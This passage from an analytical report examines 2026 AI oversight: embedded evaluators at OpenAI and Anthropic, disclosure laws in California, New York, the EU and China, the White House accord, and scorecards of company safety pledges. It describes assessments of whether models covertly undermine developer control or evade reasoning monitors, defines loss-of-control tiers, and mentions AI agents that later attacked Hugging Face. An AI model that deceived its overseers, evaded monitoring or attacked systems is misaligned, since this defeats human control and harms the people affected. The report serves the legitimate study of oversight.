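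It is also unclear who should pay for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the field. The announcement also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's business, while a small nonprofit might not be. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and has held early discussions with several organisations, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators should make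 it easier to notice if one is too lenient, provided their work overlaps.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

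The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, and that talking to METR was the job.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something the company has not cleared. A company can also enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more harshly when the information is embarrassing. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had told them they could share.

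Employees have clearer protection when they report to the government than when they talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation against employees who raise issues through its channels, and recognises their right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. METR is a private nonprofit, so this right would not cover a conversation with its staff.

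In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That would make an evaluator's work harder, because people who run safety systems often know things that nobody has written down. Charnock and colleagues consider staff conversations, documents and direct access to systems the three main sources of evidence in an embedded assessment. They also warn that employees may censor themselves when evaluators are present. The dismissals gave OpenAI's employees more reason to do so, whichever account of them is right.

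### OpenAI's four assessors

About five weeks later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards while OpenAI trains models and uses them internally.

| Assessor | Team and time | What it will assess | What it can publish |
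|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request |
| Goodfire | A group of interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, then its monitoring | OpenAI's protocols for assessors include rules on publication |
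| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A report on released models only, with redactions at OpenAI's request |

OpenAI had explained in September what it wanted from outside assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that much of the work would be checking "safety claims", specific statements about a model that can be tested against evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work of this kind, including a planned check of the claim that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control.

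Checking claims gives evaluators a definite question and makes a vague answer harder to defend. But evaluators who only check claims may miss a problem that nobody has made a claim about. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators eventually to investigate more widely, so that they can find "unknown unknowns". METR already has some of this freedom, since it can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has agreed to open up. The four assessments could show that OpenAI's safeguards are too weak for its plan to build an automated researcher by March 2028, but they do not cover whether the company should be trying to build one, or how quickly.

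Some of the assessors also have financial ties to OpenAI or have worked with it before. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent the behaviour Apollo will now look for. That experience should help its staff navigate OpenAI, but they may also be assessing methods that their earlier work helped to shape.

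Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but it would be more worrying if a company used it to keep out critics.

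### Redactions and the right to describe limits

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. Apollo Research calls this right to describe its working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. Transluce can also say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

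The right to disclose refused requests helps readers judge an evaluator's findings. Suppose two evaluators report finding no serious problems, but one adds that the company refused to show it half the records it asked for. Readers would reasonably put much less weight on that evaluator's finding. If the evaluator could not mention the refusal, they would have no reason to discount it.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Internal models are often the best evidence of where a company's research is heading, so this restriction limits what the public can learn about OpenAI's plans.

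Transluce will give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings. It can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee if going through OpenAI's managers does not work. An independent account from inside the company could be very useful to a part-time committee that can halt a release.

OpenAI's September principles also give companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a security flaw, because describing it too early could help attackers, but less sense for a judgment such as METR's view that Anthropic's models may have crossed a threshold. The company has nothing to repair in that case, and a delay mainly gives it time to prepare its response.

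### How close this comes to employee-like access

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished products and how the company trained its models. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

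OpenAI's November programme offers less than that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

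Even assessors who can talk to staff face restrictions. OpenAI has approved a list of employees whom Apollo Research can talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management probably wouldn't want management to know about that conversation beforehand.

Apollo Research cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, the assessors would need to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also gives the company considerable control over how the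 assessors can use what its employees tell them.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It said the assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's list of what that access can cover, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

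Charnock and colleagues give other reasons for caution: internal messages mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated business plans, and a court might force the disclosure of documents once a company has shared them. They suggest remedies such as supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. Anthropic faces the same risks but gave METR's team nearly as much access as its own risk assessors had, so these risks do not fully explain OpenAI's narrower terms.

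Anthropic lets METR see a great deal, but in its November assessment METR could show readers little of the most important evidence. OpenAI limits both what assessors see and what they can publish. An evaluator with Anthropic's terms is better placed to reach the right answer, though the public may still have to take that answer largely on trust.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is running the programme, since nobody forced it to, and thinks it chose good partners. But he says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling promises made under a White House accord, which he finds plausible, and does not mention Altman's commitment, which was earlier and stronger. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

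The pledges also differ from the pilots in how long the access lasts. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because a company's models and safeguards can change a lot between short visits. A company that schedules the visits may also choose times when it expects a good result. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not yet agreed on the details.

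## Plans given to governments, and whether companies keep them

Evaluators need an AI company's permission to work inside it, but governments can require companies to disclose information. California has done so since January 2026, and New York and the European Union have similar rules. These rules mostly cover models a company has already built, so officials learn little about the research it plans to do next. Officials also can't reject a research plan.

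### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) puts its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model.

Companies must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The summaries could be valuable because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, but state officials learn only what the company's own assessment found.

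A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. A court ruling that a lab had broken its own safety rules would probably harm the company more than the fine.

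New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but companies have some choice in how they show compliance. One way is to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A signatory writes a safety and security framework and gives the full version to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also sends the office a report on each model the code covers, normally before putting it on the European market. The public may see only summaries. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual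 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Europe has far more financial leverage than California.

### OpenAI's document for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 serves as the framework that California law requires and, in Europe, as the public summary of a fuller framework.

OpenAI's plan covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets out three tiers of ability for each except manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release. In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model deceives people only in narrow situations when strongly prompted to. In the middle tier, it can reliably avoid detection, even when someone is monitoring its written reasoning. In the highest tier, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring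 can't rule out that it is evading human control.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests that can show the model has not reached a new tier. A high score doesn't prove that it has, so staff also consider other evidence, such as attacks by human experts, before making an overall judgment. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

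OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This is probably the most useful part for a regulator, who could later ask whether any of those conditions had occurred. OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, so it could follow the framework without consulting any.

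California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so companies have a reason to leave their more ambitious promises out of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which it did not write to meet the law, requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level even during development. In OpenAI's document for regulators, the clearest prohibition is on deployment. OpenAI says there that a model with acceptable risk may go on to further development and internal use, but does not explicitly say that it would stop developing a model whose risk was too high.

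OpenAI gives a different reason for keeping two documents. It wants to be able to go beyond current law in the *Preparedness Framework*, where it can use its own definitions of catastrophic risk and doesn't have to rely on legal thresholds for computing power. This reason is plausible, and a company with only one document might well have removed the stronger promises. But the weaker document is the better starting point for a reader who wants to know what a court could enforce.

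### How far the rules reach into planned research

None of these Western rules requires a company to submit a research plan for approval. OpenAI's framework for regulators applies to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

European rules come closest to covering plans. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so they may have to notify it before training has finished. The Code of Practice also asks each signatory to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built, and to justify the estimate.

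That estimate is close to a roadmap for capabilities. OpenAI's public document describes the tiers but doesn't include when the company expects to reach them, though the AI Office may have seen dates in the full version. Even with those dates, officials would know roughly how capable a future model might be but very little about the research behind it. If a lab found a way for AI systems to improve themselves with much less computing power, that work might not trigger a notice.

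The US federal government has also concentrated on finished models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to these models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the order allows 30 days for a voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version. That same month, without needing a new AI law, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release.

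### China's ethics committees

China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review require some researchers to show a committee their plan before they begin. The science ministry and nine other government bodies issued the measures in 2023, effective that December. Universities, research institutes and companies that work on AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas.

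The project leader sends the committee a description of the project's purpose, methods and possible ethical risks, along with plans for controlling those risks and handling emergencies. The committee can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. It normally reviews approved projects at least once a year.

A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science and in fields such as ethics and law. It must include men and women, and some people from outside the organisation. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years.

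Some research also needs a second review by outside experts, organised by a government body or local authority. Two of the listed categories clearly concern AI: developing systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes, and developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health. In August 2025 China's industry ministry published draft measures on ethics review specifically for AI.

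The timing is much better than under the Western rules, because a committee can object before anyone has spent money on the project. The weak point is the committee's independence, because the organisation sets it up, chooses its members, and first judges whether its own research is sensitive enough to need one. This resembles the trade-off between access and independence that Schuett and colleagues described for any ethics board.

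It is also hard to tell what the reviews have achieved for the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have not published a safety framework. The experts who graded them thought their ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. They called it "complete passivity" to defer entirely to government guidance on highly advanced AI.

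| Rules | What the company produces | Who receives it | How far it covers planned research |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework, model reports, summaries of risk from internal use | The public; state officials for the summaries | Models in training or use, not proposed research |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A framework and incident reports | The public and a state office | Very little |
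| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A framework, model reports, notice of very large models | The AI Office; summaries for the public | Advance notice and a forecast of future risk tiers |
| China's ethics review measures | A project plan with its risks and controls | A committee, and outside experts for some projects | Review before sensitive work begins |

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers of controls and audits. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

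The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, in training and in use. The second is an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. An independent outside auditor then makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team, and the outside auditor. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.

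The accord itself gave no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments, which fit the four layers like this:

| Layer | What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
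| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These commitments are easier to check than most safety promises, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire one in December and hear nothing important from it for a year. The last commitment is weaker still, because a company only has to try to arrange a board meeting.

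The roadmaps will cover technical safety controls, so they don't have to mention research to make models more capable. Companies have only a month between announcing a roadmap and having minimum standards in place, so they will probably describe controls they already have or have nearly finished, at least for the first stage.

Anthropic and OpenAI already have work they can build on to meet the December deadline. Anthropic published a safety roadmap seven months before the accord. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards its promises under the accord, and in November it described how its safeguards change as a model moves from research to release. It will be worth comparing what the two companies announce with what they had already published. Meta and xAI have shared less about how they would oversee a risky model, so outsiders would learn more from even a basic roadmap from either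 of them.

### A promise that is "morally binding"

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. But a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as "nonbinding". Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

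The main penalty for breaking the promise would be embarrassment, which might matter because the public is already worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, about 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It is less clear that the administration would press a company that fell short, because AI executives and investors are among the largest donors to a political committee aligned with the president. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave it a combined $25 million in 2025.

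The accord does have a body to follow it up, the Super Intelligence Force. The White House launched this task force in early October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, one of its vice-chairs, to set up ways of reporting incidents. If the companies use them, officials may learn about failures that never appear in a roadmap.

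### Who will write the standards

The accord leaves the companies to work out standards and best practices together. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to do this, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such an organisation, FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for its members. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that Clayton used to chair, supervises FINRA and has to approve its rules.

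Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body on their own, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The companies know the most about how to contain and test their models, so they could probably write useful technical standards faster than a government. They also have an interest in standards they already meet. A body run by three of the leading developers might choose standards that are cheap for them to meet but expensive for a smaller competitor, or leave out questions they disagree on.

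Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety, security and public trust will require collaboration with others, including the US government. The three companies' plan would not meet that condition unless the companies changed it or the task force became involved.

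Three bills in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None of the three would override stronger state laws. The regulator would have much stronger powers over AI than any American official has under the accord, but these powers too would mainly apply to models, after most of the research is over.

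### How companies did on their 2023 promises

In 2023, 15 leading AI companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, share information about risks and publish reports on what their models could do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They split the promise to protect model weights, for instance, into three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator.

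Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on about 76 per cent of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which also means the companies can't be sure what they have promised.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed less than six months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

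Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of either 17 or 23 per cent. Wang and colleagues give both figures because they count Palantir, a data analysis company, as scoring zero in the text and 100 per cent in the table. They found the highest average, 92 per cent, for marking audio and images as AI-generated, but half the companies did not make models that produced either, so many earned those points without doing anything.

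Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, direct access to their models to assess risks. The other 14 companies had also promised to work towards sharing information and may have done so privately, but nobody could confirm it from what they published.

### What a score can miss

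A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't necessarily mean a company broke a promise. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and some have good reasons to keep it private. For example, a detailed account of how a lab protects its weights would help a thief. Still, at least one company met each indicator for weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

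Awarded points can also mislead. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation of children. The researchers chose to reward constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. This makes the scoring more consistent but favours companies with at least one good programme in each area.

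OpenAI, which did publish safety research, received the point for advancing it. The evidence ran to the end of 2024. That year, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had reportedly never received anything close to the computing power it was promised. An adviser can't judge whether a company does as much safety research as it said it would from a yes-or-no question about whether it does any.

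The scores are also weak evidence of whether a promise changed anything. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which all of them have commercial reasons to advertise. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The members may take safety more seriously, or they may be larger companies that publish more about everything.

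Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the companies making them, and let the public check the results. The 2026 accord is somewhat more precise now that it has dates, but nobody has published what an adequate "minimum standard" would be. It does not fit the companies well, since Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips to companies that train AI, has the same list of tasks as OpenAI. The roadmap is the only one of the five commitments that the companies have clearly agreed to announce, which limits what the public can check. A short public report from each company on all five, with the auditor's name and the date of the board meeting, would take little work and settle most arguments about compliance.

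### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes a broader assessment twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then across areas. Unlike the study of the 2023 commitments, the assessment also used journalism, outside test results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

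Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, where none got more than a D+. This category covers their plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

OpenAI's C in the index is compatible with its 83 per cent on the 2023 commitments, because a company can keep most of its promises and still get a poor grade if it promised too little. The earlier study measured whether companies had taken certain steps, many of them modest. For the index, experts judge whether a company's practices are good enough for the danger.

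The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they support having the option of a pause, but they would stop only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. They have not defined what would start or end a pause or who would decide, so it would be almost impossible to show that a company had broken such a promise.

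Axios concluded from the report, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it with anything durable. The state laws and the European code fill part of the gap, but no law has replaced the pledges to pause, which were the part of the voluntary system that limited research.

The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's own survey. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they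 disagreed. None of this makes the overall ranking implausible, but it is a reason not to read much into the difference between a C and a C+.

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It can't assess how well they protect their model weights, for example, because they rarely disclose enough. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI led in risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, OpenAI had already seen some of the unauthorised traffic from the agents that would later attack Hugging Face. It had not yet understood that traffic, so the graders couldn't have learned of the failure from any public document.
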